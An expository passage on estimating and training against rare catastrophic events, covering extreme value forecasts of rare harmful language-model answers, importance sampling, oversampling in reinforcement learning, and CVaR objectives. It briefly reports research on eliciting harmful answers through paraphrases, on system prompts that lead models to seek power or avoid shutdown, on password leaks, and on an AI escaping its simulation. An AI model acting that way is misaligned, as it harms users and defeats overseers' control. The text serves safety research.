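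A common version, known as peaks over threshold, sets a high threshold $u$ and looks only at the amounts by which observations exceed it. For a wide range of distributions, these excesses come to follow a generalised Pareto distribution as the threshold rises:

$$P(X > u + y \mid X > u) \approx \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

The scale $\sigma$ measures the typical size of the excesses, and the shape $\xi$ determines how fast the tail falls. If $\xi$ is positive, the tail is heavy and very large values remain plausible. If $\xi$ is negative, the values have an upper limit. At $\xi = 0$ the formula becomes $e^{-y/\sigma}$, an exponential decline. Statisticians call this a Gumbel-type tail because the largest of many such observations follows a Gumbel distribution.

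Suppose the robot records how hard it has to brake on each run, and crashes whenever it would need more than 8 metres per second squared. In 10,000 runs it never crashes, but in 100 of them it needs more than 3 metres per second squared. With the scale of the excesses above 3 set to 1 metre per second squared, the estimated chance of a crash depends heavily on the shape of the tail.

| Shape $\xi$ | Estimated chance of a crash per run |
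|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 in 15,000 |
| +0.2 | 1 in 3,200 |

If the penalty for a crash is 5,000, the robot should take the shortcut in the first two cases and avoid it in the third. A hundred excesses determine $\xi$ only to within about 0.2, so the data can't show whether it should take the shortcut. Extrapolation also fails if crashes don't develop from near misses. For example, a falling branch doesn't affect the braking record until it hits the robot.

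### Forecasting rare answers from language models

A chatbot's developer may test a few thousand requests before release, after which users send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use extreme value theory to predict failures at that larger scale from the smaller test. A language model picks words at random, using learned probabilities, so the same request can get a safe answer many times and then a harmful one. For each test request, the researchers measure the probability $p$ that the answer shows the unwanted behaviour. These probabilities are informative even if the behaviour never occurs during testing.

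They convert each probability into a score,

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p),$$

and assume a Gumbel-type tail, in which the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls along a straight line. They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it. Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 requests has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 has a chance of 1 in 10,000. On this line, the logarithm of $p$ shrinks by a third with every tenfold increase in requests. The forecast is 0.2% for the riskiest of 10,000 requests and 1.7% for the riskiest of 100,000.

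In their main experiment, the researchers generated 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous substances and gave them to two Claude models from 2024 and their base models. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. They were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000. If the 72% and the average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

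The new method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler one. This lower rate may be the new method's most useful advantage for safety, since an underestimate can lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

For most of these tests, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute but ignores other wordings that give the same information. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled complete answers and checked them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether at least one request would get a harmful answer more than half the time. They also forecast how often system prompts, the developers' standing instructions to a model, would lead it to seek power or avoid being shut down. Those forecasts were also accurate, but they were for artificial multiple-choice questions.

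### Measuring the tail of a single request

The method of Jones and colleagues needs an accurate probability for each request, and sampling thousands of answers to every request takes a lot of compute. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how much harmful behavior a few samples can miss. They put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely answer. When they randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

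Two groups use importance sampling: they draw answers from an altered copy of the model that fails more often, then weight each answer by how likely the original was to give it. Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimated probabilities as low as 1 in a billion. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, its method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling in the most easily checked tests, including the work of preparing the altered copy.

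Yang and colleagues reached such low probabilities partly because they chose events whose probability they could establish independently, such as whether particular words appear in a text. That choice makes the accuracy of their estimates easier to trust, but the results are less informative about realistic harms. Their models were also small, with at most 2.6 billion parameters. Long answers remain difficult because the weights multiply from word to word, as they do from step to step in a long run.

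Angell and colleagues use another language model to judge which answers are harmful, so their estimate omits any failure that the judge misses. They also found that an innocent change of wording can raise the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. One paraphrase raised it from about one in a million to 19%. A precise estimate for one request may therefore be far off for the same request worded differently.

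They then predicted the highest risk among unseen requests, and their predictions were close. However, they had written 25 paraphrases of each request and split the whole collection at random, with 30% for evaluation. The evaluation set therefore contained an average of seven or eight paraphrases of each request, so the "unseen" requests were new versions of familiar ones. After a release, users may send requests that are less similar to those already seen.

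### When tests don't resemble deployment

Suppose the robot completes 3 million runs on a dry test track without an accident. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 1 in a million for its accident rate on dry ground. But if it always crashes on ice, and the real route is icy once in 1,000 runs, its accident rate there is still 1 in 1,000. More dry runs would make the developer more confident without revealing the crashes on ice.

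Jones and colleagues assume that test requests and later requests come from the same distribution, but they acknowledge that attackers may adapt and that users may find new uses for a model. Testing on a recent sample of real requests helps, but even a random sample can lack a rare kind of case. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) uses a grid world in which about 0.15% of layouts contain many traps. A random test set of 96 layouts has an 87% chance of including none of these, while a deployment of 1,920 layouts includes about three on average. When that happens, the highest test scores all come from ordinary layouts, so the line extrapolated from them does not describe the layouts with many traps.

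The forecast was also tested on real chatbot users' messages that had been marked as toxic. The risk score was the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen because its error was large, the forecast from 250 messages underestimated the highest risk among 2,050 others by 1.8 orders of magnitude. The messages were split into the two groups at random, so a change in users can't explain the error.

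Their mathematical analysis divides such errors into several parts. Chance makes the forecast too high on average, because the method treats the top test scores as slightly less rare than they typically are. This may be why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they underestimated. The forecast is too low if the tail bends upwards or if a kind of case is missing from the test data. If the test and deployment distributions also differ, the error can be arbitrarily large at a large enough scale, even when the distributions are nearly identical by standard measures of distance. A general check that test data look like deployment data therefore can't guarantee a good forecast of the worst case.

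### Making a model's failures easier to forecast

If common cases carry no information about rare ones, a better forecasting formula can't help, so Schwarzer and Niekum change the model instead. They repeatedly split a set of training cases into a small test group and a large deployment group, forecast the worst scores in the deployment group from the scores in the test group, and fine-tune the model to reduce the forecast error.

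A model could make its forecasts more accurate by becoming reliably dangerous. This happened when researchers trained a language model to keep a password secret but didn't guard against that effect. The forecasts improved, but the highest probability of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. The researchers' main method therefore uses only the part of each correction that would lower a risk score.

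With this safeguard, forecastability training reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for training that only reduced the risk. Both kinds of training made leaks far less likely. In the grid world, forecastability training reduced the error by a factor of 14, about the same as ordinary training for higher reward, but it had a clearer advantage once the researchers also corrected the remaining systematic error. On the toxic messages, the first attempts with the main method ruined the model's replies, but a gentler version that barely changed the model reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2.

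A model might also lower its score without becoming safer, since the score was based only on the first word of the reply and the password could still leak later. To check this, the researchers sampled 8,064 longer replies each from the original and fine-tuned versions of a larger model. The original leaked the password in 388 replies, and the fine-tuned version in none.

The training can also work when tests differ from deployment in a known way. When the test group contained only the mildest attempts to extract the password, the original model's squared error rose from about 3 to 14, but training with the same mismatch still reduced the error about 59-fold. That training required samples of the harsher attempts. The method also requires risk scores for a deployment-sized set of training cases, so it is mainly useful when a developer has to make many later forecasts from small tests.

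## Showing the agent rare events more often in training

A developer can train an agent, as well as test one, by making accidents more common in a simulator and correcting for the higher frequency afterwards. The robot then has hundreds of accidents in a thousand simulated runs instead of one, and should still learn that the shortcut is worth −4.001. Frank and colleagues turned the idea into a learning algorithm in 2008.

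### How the algorithm works

The algorithm estimates how much reward to expect from each state under a fixed policy. It builds on temporal-difference learning, in which an agent updates its estimates after every step instead of waiting for the end of a run. The agent adds the reward it has just received to the discounted estimate for its new state, then moves its estimate for the previous state part of the way towards that sum.

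In the real environment, a rare event happens with probability $\varepsilon$. The simulator replaces this with an artificial probability $\hat\varepsilon$, which starts at one half, and leaves everything else alone. It changes how often a storm comes, but not what a storm does. At each step the policy picks an action, the simulator uses $\hat\varepsilon$ to decide whether a rare event happens, and the algorithm gives the result a correction weight:

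$$w = \begin{cases} \varepsilon/\hat\varepsilon & \text{after a rare event,} \\ (1-\varepsilon)/(1-\hat\varepsilon) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

It then updates the estimate $V$ for the state $s$ that the agent has just left:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\big[w\,(r + \gamma V(s')) - V(s)\big],$$

where $r$ is the reward, $s'$ the next state and $\alpha$ the step size. (The full version also passes part of each correction back to other states that the agent visited recently.)

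The algorithm sets the sampling rate itself. It keeps a running average $T$ of $\varepsilon\,(r+\gamma V(s'))$ over rare events, and another, $U$, of $(1-\varepsilon)(r+\gamma V(s'))$ over ordinary transitions. The two add up to the value of the state, so $T$ is the part that comes from rare events. The new rate is that part's share:

$$\hat\varepsilon = \frac{|T|}{|T|+|U|}.$$

For a robot that always takes the shortcut, $T$ is 0.001 × (−5,000) = −5 and $U$ is 0.999, so the rate settles at 5/5.999, or about 0.83. This is the same rate that gave a tester the most precise estimate in the previous section. An accident then has a weight of about 0.0012 and a quick delivery a weight of about 6, which turns their payoffs into −6 and +6. Training also becomes much steadier. With a step size of 0.1 and a correct estimate of −4.001, an accident moves the estimate by 0.2 points, compared with 500 in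 ordinary training.

The rate also needs a lower and an upper limit. If the first simulated run is a quick delivery, $T$ is still zero, so the formula sets the rate to zero and the robot never sees an accident. If the first run is an accident, the robot sees only accidents from then on. With limits of 0.01 and 0.99, it needs about 100 more runs on average to see the other outcome, and in this example the rate then immediately becomes 0.83.

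Frank and colleagues first tested their algorithm on small random environments where the rare event had a probability of 0.001. They gave ordinary temporal-difference learning 2,300 steps for every step of their algorithm, enough for a 90% chance of at least one rare event, but their algorithm was still more accurate. It also did nearly as well as an older method that can alter every transition probability in the simulator, not just the rate of rare events.

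### The telephone network

The larger experiment used the ten-city telecommunications network described earlier. A simple policy built a tree network, which has nine links and no spare paths, and added capacity to any link that reached 90% of its limit. A failed link stayed down for about 12 hours, and every hour of undelivered traffic incurred a penalty 200 times the daily revenue from the same traffic. Each training episode simulated ten years.

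The researchers put the true chance of at least one failure at 0.00896 per day, and the algorithm raised it to 0.155, equivalent to each link failing every 54 days instead of every 1,460. The algorithm's estimate of the network's value settled quickly, while the ordinary method's swung widely and took much longer to reach the same value. Needing fewer simulated days saves computation, because the simulator has to route all the traffic for each one.

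The 0.00896 figure seems to be a mistake, since nine links that each fail once in 1,460 days give about 0.0061. Both methods gave the same value, so they probably used the same rate and the comparison still holds. A bigger limitation is that the experiment only measured how good the tree network was, and the agent didn't use the result to build a network with spare links.

### What a developer has to know

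The correction weights contain the true probability $\varepsilon$, so someone has to supply it. If a developer enters 0.0001 for the robot's accident instead of the true value, 0.001, the algorithm will value the shortcut at +0.500, however many accidents it simulates. Frank and colleagues suggest taking $\varepsilon$ from a known failure rate. They think an agent could also learn it from data, but expect this to be difficult.

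The algorithm treats rare events as independent of the agent's actions, so it fits the robot example only if the robot always takes the shortcut. If a developer applied the same 0.001 probability to both routes, the normal route would score −5 and the shortcut −4.001, and the robot would choose the shortcut. The weights need a separate probability for each action, 0.001 for the shortcut and zero for the normal route.

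*FIRE*, the framework for edge-computing servers, keeps most of these assumptions but learns a policy instead of evaluating a fixed one. An operator runs a mobile user's software on a nearby server, moves it as the user moves, and decides whether to keep a backup elsewhere. Servers fail with a known probability of 0.01 per time step, whatever the operator does. The agent can therefore learn to keep backups, but not to avoid an unreliable server. Because failures don't depend on actions, *FIRE* can set one sampling rate per state rather than one per combination of state and action. With nine locations, that means 360 rates instead of 32,400.

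In one state in that setting, the trained agent valued running without a backup at −75.2, a backup on the same server as the main software at −81.2, and a backup on a different server at −15.1. In tests at the natural failure rate, agents trained with oversampling had lower average costs than agents trained without it, and much lower costs when a server failed. With nine locations, their costs in normal operation were higher, because backups take up space and have to move with the user.

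*FIRE* also includes a proof that its method converges to the best policy, but ordinary Q-learning does that too, given enough time and a shrinking step size. So oversampling should mainly make learning faster and less noisy. The agents trained without oversampling ended up with almost random policies, which is surprising when a failure occurs every 100 steps. The step size may explain this. *FIRE* used 0.05 for its own agent in a smaller test where the penalty for a failure was 4,000. If the other agents used the same step size, every failure moved an estimate by about 200 points, while the penalties for the delays they were trying to reduce were between 2 and 10.

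Dense reinforcement learning, the testing method described in the previous section, does not assume independence, because whether a simulated car crashes depends on how it drives. It still needs a model of how often other drivers do dangerous things.

### Leaving out the correction

Without the correction weights, the agent learns to act as if disasters were common. If half the robot's training runs end in an accident, it values the shortcut at −2,499.5 and avoids it, which is right in this case. But if an accident loses only 500, the shortcut is worth +0.499, but the robot values it at −249.5. It would refuse every route on which an accident loses more than a quick delivery gains.

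Showing accidents in half of all runs affects the robot's choice in the same way as keeping their true frequency and multiplying the loss by 999. A developer may want a milder form of oversampling. Someone who favours Buchak's cautious rule, covered in the discussion of decision weights, could show accidents in 0.2% of runs, about twice their true rate, which would give the shortcut the score of −9.0 that the rule requires. Uncorrected oversampling can also make up for a reward model that scores accidents too mildly. If the model has learned from comparisons to score the accident at −6, the robot will avoid the shortcut once accidents make up more than a seventh of its training runs. But if the developer knows the score is too mild, it is better to correct it, because the extra accidents make the robot too cautious about every other risk that the model scores correctly.

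The correction isn't needed if the network can tell the rare situation apart from the others. Suppose accidents happen only on ice, and the robot can see the ice. Half of its training runs can then be icy without distorting its estimates, because it learns separate values for icy and dry runs, and neither depends on how many runs there are of the other kind. The developer has changed how often the robot meets ice, but not what happens there. A robot that can't see the ice learns the average of the two values, which is again −2,499.5.

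### Replaying surprises

A developer without a simulator can still show the agent its recorded accidents more often. Many reinforcement-learning systems store past transitions and train on random draws from the store. Prioritised experience replay, which Tom Schaul and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2015, draws the surprising ones more often. It measures surprise by the size of the error $e_i$ that the agent made in predicting a transition, and draws transition $i$ with probability

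$$P(i) = \frac{|e_i|^{\omega}}{\sum_j |e_j|^{\omega}}.$$

With $\omega = 0$ every transition is equally likely, and a larger $\omega$ favours surprises more strongly.

Suppose the robot's store holds 10,000 runs on the shortcut, ten of them with accidents, and its estimate is already correct. A quick delivery is then about 5 points better than predicted, and an accident is about 5,000 points worse. With $\omega = 1$, the ten accidents make up half of all draws. To correct for this, the method weights each draw by $1/(N P(i))$, where $N$ is the number of stored transitions. Each accident gets a weight of 0.002 and each quick delivery a weight of 1.998, the same as when a tester simulates accidents in half of all runs. Schaul and colleagues phase in the correction, so it is only partial early in training.

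Replay can't add information that is missing from the stored experience, so a robot with no accident on record still values the shortcut at +1. Repetition can also teach a network the incidental details of ten particular crashes. And if nothing the robot sees predicts the accident, the accident will always be surprising and will keep taking up half of the training, long after the robot has learned all it can from it.

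### Inventing dangerous scenes

Self-driving companies have few recorded crashes to use in training. According to *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026), dangerous interactions take up less than 0.03% of real driving time, and nobody can safely stage them in large numbers. So developers create artificial ones, increasingly with world models, which are networks that generate what a car's cameras and other sensors would record as it drives.

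Waymo (2026) describes a world model built on Genie 3, a general video-like simulator from Google DeepMind trained on far more than driving footage. Engineers can add a tornado or an elephant by describing it in words, change the road layout, or replay a real drive with the car making a different decision. *GAIA-2* (2025) describes a similar model from the British company Wayve. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) adds synthetic collisions to the world model's own training data. Some come from a conventional simulator, which gets the physics right but offers little variety, and others come from a video generator, whose output people check by hand.

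*Model-Aware Generation* instead targets a driving system's weaknesses. It trains a simplified copy of the system, uses the copy to find scenes the system handles badly, and trains the original on those scenes. Each system improved most on the scenes generated to challenge it, which suggests that part of what it learned was specific to those scenes. *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2026) starts with the moment of a collision and works backwards to find a physically possible way for the vehicles to reach it. It reports that agents trained on these scenes drove more safely.

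A scene designed to cause a crash has no known natural probability, so developers can't give it a correction weight. That is acceptable if the self-driving car can recognise the danger and respond to it. But if the scene begins like ordinary traffic, for example with a car in the next lane that suddenly swerves, the self-driving car learns that cars in the next lane often swerve, and it may learn to brake for all of them.

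### Whether invented events match real ones

In February 2026, Waymo showed simulated scenes that included a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it. In April, one of its cars drove into floodwater in San Antonio. Waymo's announcement doesn't link the scenes to any software release, so the car may never have trained on them. Even so, being able to generate a convincing flood is clearly not enough to keep cars out of floodwater. The announcement gives no measurement of how closely generated events match real ones. Waymo considers simulations made from real dashcam videos the most faithful, but they are limited to events that someone has filmed.

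Wayve makes a stronger claim for GAIA-3, the successor to GAIA-2. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that in the company's early studies, tests with GAIA-3 closely matched the results of real driving. Comparing the two is the right check, but crashes are so rare that real driving results come almost entirely from ordinary traffic, and a simulator could match them well while still getting every collision wrong.

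*Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026), a survey, warns that a generator steered towards danger may produce physically impossible scenes or scenes where people behave unrealistically. A car that gets better at handling such scenes may be no safer on the road. The survey adds that the field has no standard way to measure how realistic generated scenes are or whether training on them makes driving safer. *OpenLongTail* (2026) comes closer to a useful test by comparing training on real footage of rare situations with training on generated footage, but the trained systems are tested in a simulator, so the comparison depends on how realistic the simulator is.

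*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) examines the opposite danger, that a world model trained on accident videos might predict collisions in ordinary driving. When the researchers had the model continue clips of uneventful driving, it rarely generated a collision. That rate may still be too high for learning probabilities, though. American drivers crash about twice per million miles, and a six-second clip at 30 miles per hour covers a twentieth of a mile, so a real crash would appear in about 1 clip in 10 million. A model that generated a crash in 1 clip in 1,000 would look reliable to anyone watching but would make crashes 10,000 times too common.

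### Trying disasters under supervision

In *Learning with catastrophes*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that we don't want it to happen even once. An agent therefore can't learn about catastrophes by trial and error in the real world. *Online Learning 2*, a post on an idea by Jessica Taylor, works out how an agent could learn about them in a separate exploration phase, where its disastrous choices do no harm because they are simulated or only shown to human overseers. Afterwards the agent must commit to one policy that almost never causes a catastrophe.

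The post treats this as a bandit problem, in which a learner chooses repeatedly among options, called arms, whose payoffs it doesn't know. Each arm is a candidate policy. On an input $x$, arm $i$ earns a reward $R(x,i)$ of at most $b$ and carries a catastrophic risk $C(x,i)$, and its payoff is

$$M(x,i) = R(x,i) - \frac{C(x,i)}{\tau}.$$

The risk tolerance $\tau$ is tiny, so $1/\tau$ is the cost of a certain catastrophe, which is 5,000 for the robot. Suppose the learner should end up within $\eta$ of the best of $K$ arms with probability $1-\delta$. A standard bandit algorithm then needs a number of trials proportional to

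$$K\left(b + \frac{1}{\tau}\right)^2 \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\eta^2},$$

which is hopeless when $\tau$ is very small.

Taylor's learner also has a guess, for every arm, about which inputs are dangerous. It measures rewards on ordinary inputs but looks for catastrophes on inputs drawn from its guess, and corrects the penalties with the usual ratio of probabilities. It then caps each penalty at $a(b+\eta)$. The number $a$ measures how bad the guess may be. An ideal guess would draw inputs exactly as often as they occur among real catastrophes, and the learner's guess must give each of them at least $1/a$ of that probability. The bound becomes

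$$K\big(b + a(b+\eta)\big)^2 \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\eta^2},$$

so the number of trials depends on the quality of the guess and no longer on the size of the catastrophe.

Suppose a quick delivery earns 1, the accident happens only on ice, and the learner, using its guess, draws ice 10% of the time, so $a = 10$. With $\eta = 0.1$, the bound is about 170,000 times smaller than the standard one. The corrected penalty on ice is 0.001 × 5,000 / 0.1 = 50, and the cap reduces it to 11. The shortcut then scores 1 − 0.1 × 11 = −0.1. This is much higher than its true value of about −4, but still slightly below the normal route's 0, so the learner rejects the shortcut.

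Clipping an accident to −1 made the shortcut look safe, but a cap does no harm here because the learner applies it after making accidents common. The post proves that this is enough if at least one arm never risks a catastrophe. That arm's payoff is at least zero, so an arm within $\eta$ of the best can't have an average penalty above $b+\eta$. Any arm bad enough for the cap to matter would exceed that limit even with the cap.

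The guess is the method's weak point. If it never draws ice, no value of $a$ is large enough, so the theorem gives no guarantee and the learner values the shortcut at +1. According to the post, it may be very difficult to find a guess with some truth in it for every arm and every input. The learner also has to know how often each input occurs in deployment. Finally, the exploration phase is harmless only if the agent's actions stay inside it, and by the post's own account this may fail with an AI system that can escape its simulation.

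A follow-up, *Online Learning 3*, drops the separate phase. An adversary chooses the inputs, and at each step the learner decides whether to deploy its choice or only observe what the choice would have done. Over $T$ steps, both the number of these observations and the total shortfall from the best arm grow in proportion to $T^{5/6}$, whatever the risk tolerance. Ignoring constants, this means 100,000 observations in a million steps. The learner must never underestimate how often it needs to check, and it still needs an arm that is always safe. *Online Learning 3* notes that many AI systems can avoid catastrophes by doing nothing, but that a self-driving car can't, as the Waymo that stopped on US 101 showed.

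## Training objectives that weight the tail

A robot trained on hundreds of simulated accidents, with the correction weights in place, still learns to maximise its average payoff. A developer who thinks the average gives disasters too little weight can change the training objective. The best-known alternative is conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average payoff over only a stated worst share of cases.

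### Averaging the worst cases

Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025), in *Return Capping*, define CVaR at level $\alpha$ as

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha q_x\,dx,$$

where $q_x$ is the $x$-quantile, the lowest payoff that at least a share $x$ of runs do not exceed. In other words, it is the average payoff in the worst $\alpha$ of cases. The worst 1% of runs on the shortcut consists of the 0.1% that end in an accident and another 0.9% that are quick deliveries, so

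$$\text{CVaR}_{0.01} = \frac{0.001 \times (-5{,}000) + 0.009 \times 1}{0.01} = -499.1.$$

The worst 0.1% contains only accidents and scores −5,000. At a level of 100%, CVaR is the plain average, −4.001.

Many papers use a shorter definition, the average of all payoffs at or below the $\alpha$-quantile. This gives the same result only when payoffs vary continuously. The 1% quantile of the shortcut is +1, so the shorter definition averages every run and gives −4.001.

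Suppose the normal route is closed and the only alternative to the shortcut is a detour that loses 400 every time. At the 1% level the robot takes the detour, because −400 is better than the shortcut's −499.1. Over 1,000 deliveries it loses 400,000, whereas taking the shortcut would lose about 4,000 on average. At the 5% level the shortcut scores −99, so the robot takes it.

The choice also depends on how the runs are grouped, as it did under Buchak's rule. If the robot treats 1,000 deliveries as one package, the worst 1% of packages contain about 4.4 accidents on average and score about −21,000. That is far better than −400,000, so the robot would choose the shortcut for the whole package even though it refuses it for each single delivery. Researchers distinguish static CVaR, which applies to the total of a whole episode, from dynamic CVaR, which is applied anew at every step. Dynamic CVaR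 makes training easier because the agent doesn't have to keep track of its total so far, as it does with static CVaR. But Mead and colleagues warn that dynamic CVaR is hard to interpret and can make an agent too cautious or too optimistic.

### Other ways to penalise a rare loss

Exponential utility, or the entropic risk measure, penalises losses according to their size. The agent maximises

$$-\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\beta R}\big],$$

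where $R$ is the payoff and a larger $\beta$ means more caution. With $\beta = 0.001$, a loss of 5,000 enters the average as $e^5$, or about 148, while a quick delivery enters as almost exactly 1. The shortcut then scores −136.6. If the accident costs only 500, it enters as 1.65 and the shortcut scores +0.35, so the robot still takes it. It stops taking the shortcut at a loss of about 692, compared with 999 under the plain average.

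How runs are grouped doesn't affect this rule, because the scores of independent runs add up. But if losses are heavy-tailed, the average inside the logarithm is infinite for every positive $\beta$. Every route with such losses then scores minus infinity, so the agent can't compare them.

A worst-case objective looks for the policy that does best in the least favourable environment:

$$\max_\pi \min_{m \in M} \mathbb{E}_m[R \mid \pi].$$

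Here $M$ is a set of environments that the developer considers possible. If one of them has an accident on every run, the shortcut scores −5,000, no matter how rare accidents really are. If the highest accident rate in $M$ is 1 in 100, the shortcut scores −49.

*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) points out that CVaR is itself a worst-case objective of this type. At the 1% level, an imaginary adversary can multiply the probability of any outcome by up to 100. The adversary raises the accident's probability from 0.1% to 10%, which again gives 0.9 − 500 = −499.1.

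A developer can also keep the plain average and limit the probability of failure:

$$\max_\pi \mathbb{E}[R \mid \pi] \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(\text{failure} \mid \pi) \le \delta.$$

The limit counts all failures equally, so a crushed parcel counts as much as a death if the developer classes both as failures. It also allows the robot to sometimes take a route that is too dangerous to take every time. Suppose the reward model scores the accident at −6, so the shortcut looks worthwhile at +0.993. With a limit of 1 failure in 2,000 runs, the robot takes the shortcut half the time.

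The table shows how three versions of the shortcut score under each objective. The normal route always scores 0, so the robot takes the shortcut whenever its score is positive.

| Objective | Loss of 5,000, 1 run in 1,000 | Loss of 500, 1 run in 1,000 | Loss of 5,000, 1 run in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −4.001 | +0.499 | +0.950 |
| CVaR at 1% | −499.1 | −49.1 | −4.0 |
| CVaR at 0.1% | −5,000 | −500 | −49.0 |
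| Exponential utility, $\beta = 0.001$ | −136.6 | +0.35 | −0.47 |
| Worst possible outcome | −5,000 | −500 | −5,000 |
| Failure limit of 1 in 10,000 | Forbidden | Forbidden | +0.950 |

An agent with exponential utility accepts the smaller loss and refuses the less likely one, while an agent under the failure limit does the opposite. An agent using CVaR refuses all three versions at both levels. Buchak and defenders of expected utility disagree about whether such extra caution is rational.

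### Learning the spread of returns

An agent can't work out the CVaR of the shortcut from its average. Ordinary value learning stores −4.001 and nothing else. Distributional reinforcement learning, which Marc Bellemare and colleagues developed in 2017, instead stores an estimate of the whole distribution of returns, $Z(s,a)$, for each state and action. The estimate should satisfy

$$Z(s,a) \overset{D}{=} r + \gamma Z(s',a'),$$

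where the sign means that both sides have the same distribution. After each step, the agent takes the distribution for the next state and action, scales it by the discount factor, shifts it by the reward it received, and moves its stored distribution towards the result.

Storing the distribution of returns lets a developer apply CVaR or exponential utility to it when the agent chooses an action. Storing it doesn't by itself make the agent cautious, because the agent can still choose the action with the highest mean.

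The stored distribution also needs enough detail to include the accident. A common design keeps a fixed number of evenly spaced quantiles. With 200 quantiles, each represents 0.5% of runs, and the lowest is at the 0.25% point. The accident affects only the worst 0.1% of runs, so all 200 quantiles of the shortcut are +1 and their mean is +1. With 1,000 quantiles, the lowest is −5,000, the other 999 are +1, and the mean is −4.001 again.

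Mead and colleagues note that most of this work optimises dynamic CVaR, and that a version adapted to static CVaR has performed poorly compared with methods that train the policy directly. Greenberg and colleagues found that distributional methods have much the same difficulties as the direct methods.

### Why CVaR training is slow

The standard way to train a policy for CVaR comes from Aviv Tamar and colleagues in 2015. It draws a batch of $N$ runs, finds the return $\hat q$ that marks off the worst share $\alpha$, and estimates the gradient as

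$$\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i:\,R_i \le \hat q} (R_i - \hat q)\,\nabla \log \pi(\text{run } i).$$

Training discards the runs with returns above $\hat q$. It makes the actions in the remaining runs less likely, in proportion to how far each run's return fell below $\hat q$.

Suppose the robot takes the shortcut half the time and trains on batches of 400 runs at the 1% level. About 82% of batches contain no accident. The four worst runs in these batches are all on the normal route and have a reward of 0, which is also the value of $\hat q$, so the policy doesn't change. Ordinary training would have moved the policy towards the shortcut on those batches. CVaR training avoids these misleading updates, but only the 18% of batches with an accident change the policy. The misleading updates return if the robot takes the normal route in fewer than 1% of runs, because those runs are then the worst in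 any batch without an accident.

Discarding the better runs can also prevent an agent from learning what to do instead. Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success" and demonstrate it in a maze. The agent earns 16 points for reaching a target and loses 1 point per step, up to 32. The short path crosses a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard takes an average of 32 points. This path has the best average score, but the long path has the best CVaR at the 5% level.

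The standard method never learned the long way. The agent sometimes took it in up to half the episodes of a batch, but those episodes scored well, so none of them was among the worst 5% that training used. In most training steps, the worst episodes were ones where the agent reached neither the guard nor the target. These all scored −32, so none fell below $\hat q$ and the gradient was zero.

More data hardly helps. Suppose a share $b$ of runs tie for the lowest return, and $b$ is larger than $\alpha$. Greenberg and colleagues prove that the chance of escaping within $n$ training steps is at most

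$$n\,e^{-2N(b-\alpha)^2}.$$

With 400 runs per batch, $\alpha$ at 5% and $b$ at 25%, the chance is below one in ten million even after a million steps.

The remedy, CeSoR, combines two changes. Training starts with all the runs and gradually narrows to the worst share over the first 80% of training steps. A sampler also learns which conditions produce the worst returns, such as a high chance of a guard, and makes them more common. Importance weights correct for the changed frequencies. The gradual start lets the agent learn from successful runs, and the sampler ensures that these successes happen under bad conditions. In the maze, each change failed on its own. Without the gradual start, the agent did not learn the long path, and without the sampler it learned the short one.

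CeSoR also did well in a driving game in which the agent follows an erratic car for 30 seconds. The car ahead makes 20 decisions per episode, each with a 0.2% chance of an emergency stop. CeSoR improved CVaR at the 1% level by 28% over the baselines, and it avoided the rare crashes of an agent trained on average return. The standard CVaR method did worse than that agent even on CVaR. In a third test, the agent rented servers to handle user requests. CeSoR normally kept five servers and added more when demand surged, while the standard method always kept eight.

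A developer can use CeSoR only if they can control some of the training conditions. Its importance weights also don't fully correct for the oversampling of very rare events, because Greenberg and colleagues keep the weights between 0.2 and 5 for numerical stability. If the sampler raised the robot's accident from 0.1% to 50% of runs, the correct weight for those runs would be 0.002, but the lower limit would set it to 0.2, which is 100 times too large.

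### Capping the good runs

Mead and colleagues keep the good runs but cap their returns. Training maximises the average of $\min(R, C)$, and they prove that this leads to the policy with the best CVaR if the cap $C$ equals that policy's own $\alpha$-quantile. If the robot must choose between the shortcut and the detour at the 1% level, the best policy is the detour, so $C$ is −400. A quick delivery then counts as −400 too, and the shortcut averages

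$$0.999 \times (-400) + 0.001 \times (-5{,}000) = -404.6,$$

slightly worse than the detour's −400.

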